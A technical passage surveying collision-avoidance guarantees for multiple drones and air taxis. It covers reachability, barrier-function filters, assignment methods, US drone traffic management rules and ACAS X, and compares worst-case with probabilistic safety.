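The two calculations are correct, but each uses a different manoeuvre. Let $m_1(u)$ and $m_2(u)$ be the smallest margins to the two cargo drones during a manoeuvre $u$. Then

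$$\max_u\, \min\{m_1(u),\, m_2(u)\} \ \le\ \min\big\{\max_u m_1(u),\ \max_u m_2(u)\big\}.$$

The left side is the true joint margin, here $-4$ metres. The right side is the margin obtained by intersecting the two pairwise safe sets, here $+3$ metres. It is larger because it allows a left turn for one threat and a right turn for the other at the same moment. The intersection can therefore be dangerously large, including states from which the aircraft cannot avoid both threats.

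A *leaky corner* is the set of states that are safe with respect to each constraint alone but not with respect to all of them together. The first drone can wait until it is about 30 metres away to swerve around either cargo drone alone, but it has to start about 60 metres away to go around both. The leaky corner on this line is therefore the stretch between about 30 and 60 metres away.

Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis. One flies at 110 knots towards two others that are 1.3 and 1.4 kilometres away and approaching on different headings. Each pair is inside its safe set, and all three aircraft try to avoid a collision, but they still come closer than the required distance. The simulation shows that pairwise avoidance fails from this state, but finding out whether a joint manoeuvre could have worked would require a joint computation. Because the air taxis can change speed,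 the computation needs five state variables for a pair and nine for three aircraft. Choi and colleagues computed the pairwise set in under an hour on a graphics processor, but with 100 grid points per variable, the grid for three aircraft would have $10^{18}$ points. They describe finding leaky corners without such a computation as an open problem.

### Giving each aircraft one other to avoid

The cargo drones in the first example did nothing to help. If the left-hand one had also moved left, the gap between them would have widened. In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) use this kind of cooperation to prove a guarantee for three aircraft.

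In the two-aircraft game, one aircraft can avoid the other whatever the other does. Only one aircraft in each pair therefore has to act, and the other is free to deal with a third. A *mixed integer program*, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, decides who avoids whom. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if aircraft $i$ must avoid aircraft $j$, and 0 otherwise. The program solves

$$\max \sum_{i\ne j} c_{ij}\,a_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{ij}+a_{ji}\le 1, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}\le 1.$$

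The first constraint stops two aircraft from both using their control to resolve the same conflict. The second limits each aircraft to avoiding one other at a time, because the pairwise guarantee covers no more than that.

The rewards $c_{ij}$ depend on $s_{ij}$, the value function for aircraft $i$ avoiding aircraft $j$. If $s_{ij}$ is above a threshold $K$, the pair isn't in conflict from $i$'s side and the reward is $-1$, so the program leaves $a_{ij}$ at 0. Otherwise the reward is a fixed positive number. For three aircraft, the rewards are:

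| | Avoids 1 | Avoids 2 | Avoids 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | – | 36 | 9 |
| Aircraft 2 | 4 | – | 25 |
| Aircraft 3 | 16 | 1 | – |

The three largest rewards form a cycle in which aircraft 1 avoids 2, 2 avoids 3 and 3 avoids 1. Having 1 avoid 2 has a reward of 36 and rules out only two other assignments, 1 avoiding 3 and 2 avoiding 1, whose rewards total 13. The best solution therefore always has 1 avoid 2 when $s_{12}$ is below the threshold. The same comparison gives 25 against 5 for 2 avoiding 3, and 16 against 10 for 3 avoiding 1.

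If $s_{12}$, $s_{23}$ and $s_{31}$ are all nonnegative at the start, then whenever one of them falls to $K$, the responsible aircraft applies its best avoiding control, which keeps that value from falling below zero. The cycle covers all three pairs, so no aircraft enters another's danger zone.

The direction of the cycle must stay fixed because the pairwise game isn't symmetric. While aircraft 1 is avoiding aircraft 2, aircraft 2 may enter a state from which it could no longer avoid aircraft 1 on its own. If the two then swapped roles, the guarantee would be lost. Every aircraft in the cycle gives way to one other, so none has the highest or lowest priority, unlike in sequential path planning.

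Chen and colleagues simulated Dubins vehicles with the same speed, turn rate and danger distance as Mitchell's two-aircraft test case. They compared the program with a simpler rule under which each vehicle avoids the other vehicle with the lowest safety value. In one three-vehicle run under the simpler rule, vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other while vehicles 2 and 3 drew closer. The vehicles then switched which vehicle they were avoiding, kept getting closer, and came within the danger distance at 1.6 time units. With the program, all three vehicles were in conflict by 0.8 time units, and the cycle resolved the conflicts by 1.5.

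In an eight-vehicle example, the program again brought every vehicle to its goal without a violation. The simpler rule led to violations, and two vehicles got stuck alternating between avoiding each other and turning back towards their goals, moving further from those goals as they did so. The researchers also ran 200 random trials for each group size from three to eight. The three-vehicle trials had no violations, as the theorem guarantees. In larger groups the program did significantly better than the simpler rule, but Chen and colleagues claim no guarantee for groups of that size.

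The proof does not extend beyond three aircraft because each aircraft can take responsibility for only one pair. Three aircraft form three pairs, so every pair can be covered. Four aircraft form six pairs, and eight form 28. If all eight aircraft are in conflict with one another, at least 20 pairs have no aircraft responsible for them. The program can then only postpone the less urgent conflicts, which may resolve on their own.

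Even for three aircraft, the theorem requires each one to carry out its assignment. The model also leaves out wind, although an engineer could add it to each pairwise game as another disturbance.

### Adding a fourth aircraft

*A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends any method that works for $N$ aircraft to $N+1$. To extend the three-aircraft method, it treats the fourth aircraft as an outsider. The other three resolve their own conflict, which fixes their paths for the next few seconds. The outsider is safe if it is never in conflict with more than one of them during that time, because it can then follow the solution to the two-aircraft game.

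The dangerous places for the outsider are where the conflict regions of two of the others overlap. If $P_i(t)$ contains the outsider's states that are in conflict with aircraft $i$ at time $t$, the region to avoid is

$$S(t) = \big(P_1(t)\cap P_2(t)\big)\ \cup\ \big(P_1(t)\cap P_3(t)\big)\ \cup\ \big(P_2(t)\cap P_3(t)\big).$$

A quick test compares the outsider's precomputed forward reachable set with $S(t)$ at each moment. If the two never intersect, the outsider can't be in two conflicts at once, however it steers. If they do intersect, a slower backward computation can check whether some steering still avoids $S(t)$. Both computations use only the outsider's own state variables, so the grid stays small.

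When no aircraft qualifies as the outsider, one of the four has to leave, for instance by changing altitude. To allow time for this, Dhinakaran and colleagues enlarge the danger zone to include every state from which two aircraft could come too close within the exit time. For drones that fly at 10 metres per second and need 3 seconds to leave, this increases the spacing by up to 60 metres. The four-aircraft guarantee therefore holds only if one aircraft qualifies as the outsider or there is free airspace above or below.

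### Matching defenders to rogue drones

Pairwise games are easier to combine when the aim is to catch drones, because each defender needs to catch only one intruder. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* lists such multiplayer games among the method's applications. In 2014 Chen, Zhou and Tomlin proposed combining the pairwise solutions by *maximum matching*, which pairs as many defenders with intruders as possible without using any of them twice.

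Suppose four rogue drones are heading for a stadium with three defenders. The pairwise games show that defender 1 can catch rogue 1 or 2, defender 2 can catch only rogue 1, and defender 3 can catch rogue 2 or 3. Sending defender 1 after rogue 1 would leave defender 2 with no rogue it is sure to catch. The maximum matching assigns defender 1 to rogue 2, defender 2 to rogue 1 and defender 3 to rogue 3. This guarantees three interceptions, so at most one rogue drone gets through.

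If the matching contains $m$ pairs and there are $n$ rogue drones, at most $n-m$ can reach the target. The bound may be pessimistic, because two defenders working together can sometimes trap a drone that neither could catch alone. It also assumes that the defenders don't interfere with one another. If they have to avoid one another while chasing, each must satisfy several constraints with one control, and leaky corners return.

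### A learned policy that avoids crowding

Choi and colleagues' layered method, introduced in the earlier section on San Francisco, is designed to keep aircraft out of leaky corners. Its learned policy steers aircraft away from crowded areas, so the CBVF filter should have only one nearby aircraft to handle.

To decide what counts as a crowd, the researchers use two pairwise value functions. In the first, both aircraft cooperate to stay apart. In the second, $V_{\text{worst}}$, the other aircraft is hostile. The *conflict range* is the shortest distance beyond which even a hostile aircraft poses no threat:

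$$r_c = \min\{\, r : V_{\text{worst}} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every relative state at a distance of } r \text{ or more}\,\}.$$

If an aircraft has only one other aircraft within $r_c$, the two can cooperate to avoid each other, and each aircraft outside that range can keep clear of the first without its help. Choi and colleagues use this to prove that the first aircraft can avoid all the others. They don't prove that the others can avoid one another, and they say that checking every combination of interactions remains an open problem.

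The ranges they used seem too short for this definition. Crazyflie drones must stay half a metre apart, and their range is 1 metre. They may fly at 1 metre per second and brake at half a metre per second squared, so each needs a metre to stop. Two drones that met head-on at that speed, a metre apart, would violate the separation even if both braked. The range is just enough if both fly at their normal speed of half a metre per second and both brake. Air taxis must stay 2,200 feet apart, and their range of 4,600 feet is likewise enough if two of them meet head-on at their normal 110 knots and both turn away. A hostile aircraft would require a longer range. The range affects only the training, so a short range weakens the link between the proof and the policy but does not make the pairwise filter wrong.

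During training, the policy receives a penalty whenever two or more other aircraft are within the range:

$$C = \sum_{j} \max\{0,\ r_c - d_j\}\times\max\{0,\ -p_j\cdot v_j\},$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to aircraft $j$, and $p_j$ and $v_j$ are its relative position and velocity. The second factor is zero for an aircraft that is moving away. A single nearby aircraft costs nothing, because the filter can handle it.

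Using the filter from the start would hinder learning by blocking many of the manoeuvres the policy needs to try. The first half of training therefore has neither filter nor penalty. The researchers then switch the filter on with a required separation of zero and gradually raise the separation to its full value, lengthening the conflict range along with it.

Each aircraft computes the barrier value for every neighbour it can detect, then filters its command to avoid the neighbour with the lowest value. The filter normally assumes that the other aircraft solves the same optimisation and shares in the avoidance. But aircraft 1's most urgent neighbour may be aircraft 2 while aircraft 2 is avoiding aircraft 3. Aircraft 1 then can't count on aircraft 2 to cooperate, and the pairwise guarantee no longer holds for that pair.

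### Tests of the layered method

In simulations with quadrotors, Choi and colleagues compared the layered method with a learned barrier function (DG-PPO) and a hand-designed one. They trained with four drones and tested with eight, whose starting points and goals lay in random order along two parallel lines. Over 25 runs, the drones were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded positions with DG-PPO and 8.8% with the hand-designed barrier. With the layered method there were no violations, and all the drones reached their goals. Choi and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing 100% safety, but 25 runs without a violation are consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 11% of runs.

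A separate comparison tested the training itself, with six drones each flying through three waypoints. Without safety measures in training, drones had several others within the conflict range 21.9% of the time. Training with the filter reduced this to 16.9%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 15.1%. Another variant reduced it to 6.9%, but drones can easily avoid crowds by making less progress, and these reached only 1.7 waypoints on average, compared with 2.4 for the full method.

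The researchers also flew three Crazyflie 2.0 drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, and one laptop computed all their commands. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second policy took longer because the filter, which was turned on for the flight, pushed one drone away from its first waypoint and it had to go round again. This is evidence that training with the filter makes flights more efficient. The comparison is not strong evidence about safety, since the same filter protected the drones in both cases.

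In the air-taxi simulations described earlier, some near-collisions remained even with the full method. Choi and colleagues also recorded how often an aircraft had several others within its conflict range:

| Training | 8 aircraft merging | 16 aircraft crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Filter only | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Filter and penalty | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Training with the filter alone increased crowding, and the penalty reversed most or all of the increase. In the merging traffic, the full method still had a higher crowding percentage than training with no safety measures, but its flights were much shorter. If the percentages are shares of flight time, an average flight spent about 14 seconds in a crowd with the full method, 16 seconds without safety measures and 34 seconds with the filter alone.

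The method works only in level flight so far. Choi and colleagues say they also haven't tested fixed-wing aircraft, onboard sensing or the effects of limited communication range. An aircraft that could climb would have more ways out of a leaky corner, but the pairwise computation would need more variables.

### When the constraints have no common solution

A drone with several neighbours can also put one barrier constraint per neighbour into its filter and look for a command that satisfies them all. In a leaky corner, there may be no such command. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. Each drone has three inputs, so 150 drones have 450 inputs but 11,175 pairwise constraints.

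They prove that the constraints are compatible if, from each drone's point of view, all the others lie in the same *octant*, one of the eight regions into which three perpendicular planes divide space. The calculation uses each drone's position projected half a second ahead. A drone in this arrangement can satisfy every constraint by accelerating hard enough in a direction that takes it away from all the others at once.

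The proof doesn't limit how much acceleration that takes. In the example with the cargo drones 40 metres ahead, the first drone would get around both if it accelerated sideways at about 10 metres per second squared, but it can manage only 4. The constraints would still be compatible in Zhong and colleagues' sense.

The condition is also very hard to satisfy. It fails for any drone with one neighbour ahead and another behind. If it applies to every pair of drones, it can't hold for more than eight, because any nine points in space include three that form an obtuse angle. In practice each drone accounts only for its neighbours, and the filter penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them. The filter therefore steers drones towards compatible arrangements but doesn't guarantee them.

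Zhong and colleagues simulated 50, 100 and 150 drones in three kinds of encounter, with 100 runs of each. When two groups totalling 150 drones flew at each other head-on, 95.6% of the drones reached their destinations without a collision, compared with 89.5% and 89.1% for two existing barrier methods. The filter had no solution in an average of 164 control steps per drone, compared with more than 215 for the existing methods. In another test, inner and outer rings of drones flew through each other, and all the drones reached their destinations without a collision, although the filter had no solution in about 70 steps per drone. Drones can therefore avoid collisions even when the filter has no solution, but no barrier guarantee applies during those steps.

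The researchers also flew groups of four, six and eight small drones that swapped positions across a circle, and none collided. Half of each group flew at 1.5 metres and the other half at 0.9 metres, which made the crossing less crowded than at a single height.

### Barriers measured in time

In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) measure danger in seconds rather than metres. Their *adversarial time-to-collision* is the shortest time in which one aircraft could hit another if it chased as hard as it could while the other flew straight on. The filter is designed to keep that time above a critical value for every pair. A fast aircraft far away can therefore count as more dangerous than a slow one nearby.

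Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove that the filter keeps every pair above the critical time against any pursuer, as long as the optimisation has a solution, but they leave open when a solution exists. Computing the exact time takes too long in flight, so the working version uses a neural network that estimates the time for one assumed style of pursuit. The network's average error was under 1.5 seconds for collisions less than 30 seconds away. Because it can overestimate the time as well as underestimate it, they state that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the working version.

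They simulated eight fighter-like aircraft crossing a sphere 7.5 kilometres wide for 50,000 seconds, and counted collisions when two came within 200 metres:

| Collisions per 100 seconds | No filter | Distance barrier | Time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pursuers | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Three slower pursuers | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Three faster pursuers | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |

Without pursuers, these rates correspond to about 85, 17 and 6 collisions over the simulation. Six is a large improvement but would be unacceptable in real traffic, since the run represents only 14 hours of flying. The advantage depended on the task. When the aircraft flew in formation with slower pursuers, the distance barrier had no collisions and the time barrier had about 14.

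A related paper, *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026), gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of an absolute one. It proves that the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair of aircraft. If each pair has a risk of one in 10,000, the upper bound on the total risk is 0.28% for eight aircraft and about 12% for 50. For 150 aircraft, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information about the risk.

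This proof assumes that one set of commands satisfies every pair's constraint at all times. A second result adds an emergency manoeuvre and assumes that avoiding one aircraft never breaks the constraint with another. That assumption fails in a leaky corner.

| Method | What the proof gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Octant condition | All the constraints have a common solution | No limit on acceleration, and each drone's neighbours in one octant |
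| Time barrier | No pair falls below the critical time | A common solution exists, and the times are exact |
| Probabilistic time barrier | A limit on the total collision risk | A common solution exists |

### How far a guarantee for three would go

For two aircraft, reachability can guarantee safety even if one of them is hostile. For three, the guarantee requires all of them to cooperate, and for four it also requires a successful test or room to leave. None of these methods proves a larger group in free flight safe without assuming that the conflicts can be resolved. Sequential path planning is proven safe for any number of drones, but only while they keep to their reservations.

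Whether it is enough to handle conflicts among three drones depends on the density of traffic. In the earlier rough estimate for 700 drones at one height, an average flight included about one three-way conflict. If resolving it takes 10 seconds, there is about a 17% chance that a fourth drone joins before then, so roughly one flight in six would include a four-way conflict. With 70 drones and a tenth of the deliveries, only about one flight in 5,500 would. At 3,300 flights a day, that is about one four-way conflict a week, so sending one drone to another altitude could be practical.

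## What operating drone traffic systems do

Several American companies already reserve airspace for their drones before takeoff and check their reservations against one another's, much as sequential path planning requires. But the standard these services follow requires drones to spend a minimum share of their flight time inside the reserved airspace, whereas robust trajectory tracking aims to prove that a drone never leaves it. The system airliners use to avoid collisions in flight follows fixed rules, but the newer family of systems designed to replace it relies on probabilities.

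### Rules and approved services

As of early December 2026, the FAA's rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was not yet in force. The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025, took comments until 6 October, and reopened the comment period in January 2026, according to its reopening notice. The proposed Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 would let the FAA certify companies that provide automated traffic services (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026). The FAA sent the final version of Part 108 to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

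Until a new rule takes effect, operators need waivers or exemptions from the existing ones. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes an interim process in which the agency evaluates traffic services. Operators who use an accepted service can cite it as a safety measure in their applications, though acceptance is not certification. The FAA accepted the first two services, from the delivery companies Zipline and Wing, in July 2024, and two more, from DroneUp and ANRA Technologies, that October. These dates come from *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), which the United States presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization. By June 2025, twelve providers had signed the industry's data-sharing agreement, and accepted services had spread to new areas in Arkansas, New York, North Carolina, Texas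 and Utah. Airspace Link received its acceptance letter that September, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace Link receives FAA approval for UTM service provision*. All these acceptances concern conflicts between flight plans.

The flight records are still short. The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country*, citing the Department of Transportation, reports more than 70,000 flights in the first phase of BEYOND, an FAA test programme, including over 48,000 beyond the operator's sight. Even if none of those 48,000 had ended in a collision between drones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate would be about one in 16,000 flights. At the 33,000 deliveries a day estimated earlier, a rate that high would mean about two collisions a day.

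The main regulation for U-space, the European Union's drone traffic system, has applied since January 2023. In airspace that a member state designates for U-space, operators need authorisation for each flight, and service providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. European guidance names the standard used in the United States as a possible way to comply, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

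### How suppliers compare flight plans

That standard, published by the standards organisation ASTM (2021), covers how *UAS service suppliers* exchange information. These suppliers are companies, or operators' own departments, that manage flight plans. A supplier describes each flight as an *operational intent*, a chain of four-dimensional volumes, each of which is a block of airspace with a start and end time. Two volumes conflict only if they overlap in both space and time, so two drones can use the same block one after the other.

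Suppose a pharmacy has reserved the airspace along a street from 14:00 to 14:02, and a grocer then plans a delivery along the same street. The grocer's supplier asks a shared *discovery service* which other suppliers have flights in the area. The grocer's supplier then gets the details of the pharmacy's flight directly from the pharmacy's supplier and compares the two flights' volumes. If they overlap, the grocer chooses another time or route and the supplier checks again. Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, an interview with a co-chair of the group behind the standard, describes the same cycle of detecting conflicts and adjusting plans.

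The discovery service records a new reservation only if the supplier can show that it has the current version of every other reservation in the area. Two suppliers therefore can't claim the airspace over the same street at the same moment without noticing. The open-source project InterUSS maintains software for this service and describes it in *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*.

Where the regulator forbids overlaps between flights of equal priority, a later reservation has to fit around earlier ones. This is sequential path planning with the drones ranked by filing time, and it has the same drawbacks as any fixed order. ASTM is revising the standard to address some of these drawbacks, including by covering how an urgent flight can displace others and how operators can negotiate.

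Fixed blocks take up much more airspace than the moving reservations in the San Francisco simulations. Suppose drones fly along a lane at 12 metres per second, and each reserves 720-metre blocks of the lane for one minute per block. The next drone can enter a block only after that minute ends, so the lane carries at most 60 drones an hour. With moving reservations and a 10-metre separation, the limits were 2,160 an hour in the lighter wind and 540 in the stronger. Blocks lasting 10 seconds would raise the limit to 360, but a drone running a few seconds late would miss its slot.

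### Staying inside 95% of the time

The ASTM standard requires a drone to be inside its active volumes for at least 95% of total flight time, as quoted in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024). According to the FAA's checklist for the interim approvals, the *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), the supplier checks each operator's compliance over a period of days or flight hours.

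If 700 drones are in the air and each operator only just meets the requirement, on average 35 are outside their volumes at any moment. The check combines an operator's recent flights, so an operator with 20 equally long flights could pass even if one was outside its volumes from start to finish, as long as the other 19 never left theirs. The percentage also doesn't limit how far a drone may stray.

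A tracking error bound limits how far a drone can be from its planned path at every moment of every flight, but only if the drone model and the wind limits are right. The 95% figure comes from recorded flights, so it reflects everything that went wrong on them, including problems nobody thought to model. However, it may not hold for different weather or routes.

The two kinds of reservation also leave different amounts of room between drones. With a 5-metre tracking bound and a 10-metre minimum separation, planned positions have to be 20 metres apart. The ASTM rule against overlaps allows two volumes to share a wall, so drones flying on either side of it could collide without leaving their volumes.

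Xue and colleagues at NASA calculated how a gap between volumes would affect the probability of collision. They assumed that each drone's position follows a normal distribution, with a 95% probability that the drone is inside its volume, and counted two drones as colliding if they were within about 10 feet of each other. The table gives the probability that a pair is in collision at a given moment.

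| Arrangement of volumes | No gap | With gap | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an acute angle | 3.2 in a million | 0.75 in a million | 500 feet |
| Same, larger volumes | 4.4 in a million | 1.0 in a million | 500 feet |
| Same, smaller volumes | 11 in a million | 0.45 in a million | 500 feet |
| Side by side | 210 in a million | 0.057 in a million | 100 feet |

A 100-foot gap between the parallel volumes reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,700. A 500-foot gap between the angled volumes of the original size reduces it by a factor of only about four. Without a gap, the smaller volumes are riskier than the larger ones, partly because the drones are closer together. An operator that used a better calculation to shrink its volumes but left no gap between them could therefore increase the risk of collision. Xue and colleagues propose requiring enough separation in space or time to meet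 a target level of safety.

Their figures for collisions per flight hour are much too low. The calculation multiplies the probability in the table by the time both volumes are active and divides by total flight time, which gives the share of flight time spent in collision, not the number of collisions. Two drones passing at a relative speed of 20 metres per second are within 10 feet of each other for only about a quarter of a second, so the number of collisions per hour would be about 15,000 times higher. For the angled volumes with no gap, this raises the rate from 5.3 collisions per 100 million flight hours to about one per 1,250. The error does not affect the comparison between volumes with and without a gap.

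The assumption of a normal distribution is also hard to check for rare, large deviations, which matter most. If the assumption holds, a volume that contains the drone all but one-millionth of the time needs to be only about two and a half times as wide as a 95% volume. But a drone that loses a motor or flies to the wrong waypoint can end up much further away than the distribution predicts.

### Sizing volumes by reachability

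Reachability can also determine the size of the volumes. In *A Framework for Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility Strategic Deconfliction*, Thompson, Xu and Wei do this with DryVR, a tool that estimates reachable sets from simulated trajectories without solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They simulate 500 to 2,000 flights along a route, with varied starting positions and speeds. DryVR uses 15 to 20 of these flights to estimate how quickly neighbouring trajectories spread apart, then calculates a tube around the trajectories. The researchers use the remaining flights to test whether the tube is large enough. Each volume covers a fixed period, and successive volumes overlap in time so that a drone can arrive slightly early or late.

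They then simulated 1,000 new flights along each of three routes and measured how often the aircraft were inside a valid volume.

| Route | Approximate flight time | Positions inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly normal flight | 15 minutes | 98.52% |
| Short circular route | 8 minutes | 92.19% |
| Sharp turns, frequent changes of speed and height | 25 minutes | 79.55% |

Only the first route would meet the 95% requirement on its own. About 88% of the recorded positions across all three routes were inside the volumes. Thompson and colleagues attribute the third route's poor result to the time an aircraft takes to turn or change speed. The aircraft followed an ordinary autopilot that did not steer to stay inside the volumes. A Hamilton-Jacobi tracking computation would also have supplied a controller to keep the aircraft inside them.

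The size of the volumes was sensitive to uncertainty about speed. When the researchers widened the range of starting speeds from 20–24 to 16–26 metres per second, the average area of a volume on the first route grew from 0.44 to 1.3 square kilometres. A volume that size would cover about 5% of the area in the San Francisco city simulation. On the third route, the volumes averaged only 0.03 square kilometres with the narrower range.

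In its checklist, the FAA asks suppliers to explain how they calculate volumes and to provide evidence that drones will stay inside them. It does not prescribe a method, and suppliers can propose other ways of meeting its criteria. A supplier could therefore submit volumes based on a Hamilton-Jacobi tracking bound, but it would have to use flight data to show that the model and the wind limits were realistic.

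### TCAS and ACAS X

A strategic service compares only the flights that operators have submitted to it. Operators in the American programme must also have a way to avoid crewed aircraft, either human observers or a *detect-and-avoid* system, which finds nearby aircraft and keeps the drone away from them.

Airliners carry the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a rough time to collision. For example, two aircraft 6 kilometres apart and closing at 240 metres per second have 25 seconds. When this time falls below a limit that depends on altitude, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so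 that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

TCAS is unsuitable for small drones because most have no transponder and some can't climb fast enough to follow its commands. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS also issues no commands to climb or descend, and most drone traffic would fly at 200 to 500 feet.

*ACAS X* is a newer family of systems designed to replace TCAS and extend collision avoidance to other aircraft. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small drones. ACAS sXu can recommend turns as well as climbs and descents. RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, issued its ACAS sXu standard in December 2022, and the FAA checklist refers to that standard.

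ACAS X chooses its commands with a table that engineers calculate in advance. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the two aircraft's difference in height, each one's vertical speed, the time until they are close horizontally and the command already in effect. A probabilistic model describes how the aircraft may move over the next second. The engineers assign a high cost to a collision and lower costs to alerts and to changes of command. They then work backwards in time to find the lowest expected cost $J$ from each state:

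$$J(s) = \min_a \Big\{\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\, J(s') \,\Big\}.$$

Here $a$ is a command (including no command), $c$ is its immediate cost and $P$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. In flight, the sensors don't determine the state exactly, so the system averages each command's expected cost over the states consistent with their readings and picks the command with the lowest average.

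As a simplified example of how the system decides when to alert, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1, an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and an alert cuts the probability of a collision from $p$ to $0.1p$. The expected penalty is $0.01 + 0.1p$ with an alert and $p$ without one, so the system should alert when $p$ is above about 1.1%. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.001, the threshold would fall to about 0.11%. The real calculation also includes the option of waiting another second, which may show that no alert is necessary but leaves less time to manoeuvre.

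### Expected cost and the worst case

Reachability and ACAS X use the same kind of backward calculation, but reachability takes the worst of the possible next outcomes, while ACAS X averages over them. The ACAS X table also quickly becomes too large as state variables are added.

Reachability classifies the drone in the opening example, 23 metres from a wall, as unsafe because a steady push would drive it into the wall. Now suppose each gust lasts a tenth of a second and is equally likely to push the drone forwards or back, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 gusts push forwards is about one in a trillion. Even counting the other sequences that cause a crash, the total risk is well below one in a million. A system that minimises expected cost would therefore gain little from braking earlier.

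If the gusts are independent, the worst-case method wastes airspace. But a gust in a street can easily push one way for four seconds, and then the probabilistic model badly underestimates the risk. The worst-case method works without an estimate of how likely a steady push is, as long as the push is no stronger than the limit.

In encounters between aircraft, the probabilistic method can treat a sudden turn towards the other aircraft as unlikely, which reduces false alarms from harmless passing traffic but doesn't eliminate them. At the 1.1% threshold above, about 99 encounters in 100 would have ended without a collision if the system had not issued an alert. Worst-case sets can also produce few false alarms in orderly traffic, as the three in about 1,600 Oakland cases suggest. A busy street is harder for them, because many drones will pass close enough for a worst-case turn to cause a collision.

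Regulators can express an acceptable risk as a probability, which makes ACAS X easier to assess than a worst-case guarantee. A common measure is the *risk ratio*, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. A ratio of 0.2 means one near-collision with the system for every five without it. Engineers estimate the ratio by simulating a large set of encounters. For ACAS sXu, the FAA checklist accepts summary results from a defined set of encounters. The estimate depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real traffic, and it can easily miss a rare combination of events.

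A Hamilton-Jacobi proof covers every combination of events that the model allows, but a regulator would still need evidence about the sensors, the software and the wind limits. Worst-case and probabilistic methods could work together. The first could search for dangerous encounters to add to the simulations, and the second could choose a manoeuvre when none is safe against every possibility. ACAS X always has a best-scoring command to give, even when it can't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

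### When the assumptions fail in service

NASA tested drone traffic management with real aircraft in four stages between 2015 and 2019, finishing over Reno, Nevada, and Corpus Christi, Texas. These tests and later FAA trials helped develop the data exchange and the ASTM standard. But according to Xue and colleagues, nobody had shown that services meeting the standard would keep the risk of collision acceptably low. They add that regulators need to understand the risk before allowing routine flights, but only routine flights can provide enough representative data.

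One gap in that data is how accurately small drones follow their plans. Xue and colleagues report that most operators in the field tests reserved rectangular boxes, and suggest that one reason was the lack of information about tracking errors. Engineers need the same information to set realistic disturbance limits for a Hamilton-Jacobi computation.

Navigation errors can also go unnoticed. According to Wing, conformance monitoring uses the positions that drones report. If a satellite receiver among tall buildings places a drone 15 metres from its true position, the drone can appear to be inside its own volume while it is in a neighbouring drone's. A filter based on reachability would miss the error too, because it assumes that the drone's state is known.

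A drone that loses its radio link need not cause a conflict if it continues along its reserved path, but many drones turn back or land instead, which can take them into airspace reserved for others. The ASTM standard defines a service that warns other suppliers when a drone leaves its volume, but in its ICAO paper of September 2025, the United States still listed this service as a capability to be added. The conformance check described above happens after the flight, so it cannot prevent such a conflict. Sequential path planning would have to treat the stray drone as an intruder, and its guarantee would apply only if the other drones could detect the intruder in time.

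Even a working link causes delay. The FAA asks operators, in its checklist, to account for signal delay and their own response time. If a helicopter at 60 metres per second and a drone at 15 fly towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by 225 metres during a three-second delay. If a reachability computation left out the delay, the drone would turn too late.

Many aircraft don't take part in drone traffic services. Drone operators can choose whether to join the American programme, and some crewed aircraft don't broadcast their position. The FAA's 2025 proposal would require drones to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position but would generally give drones priority over those that don't. Ryan reports that right of way was still in dispute in December 2026. The existing ASTM standard for detect-and-avoid systems requires drones to detect both kinds of aircraft, but ASTM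 says several operators have won FAA approval by other methods.

In September 2017, a hobby drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter off Staten Island, New York, in a collision that involved both a non-participating aircraft and human error. The helicopter landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the drone's pilot had deliberately flown it out of sight, about 2.5 miles away, and didn't know the helicopter was nearby. The drone had no system for detecting other aircraft, so its ability to turn or descend didn't help.

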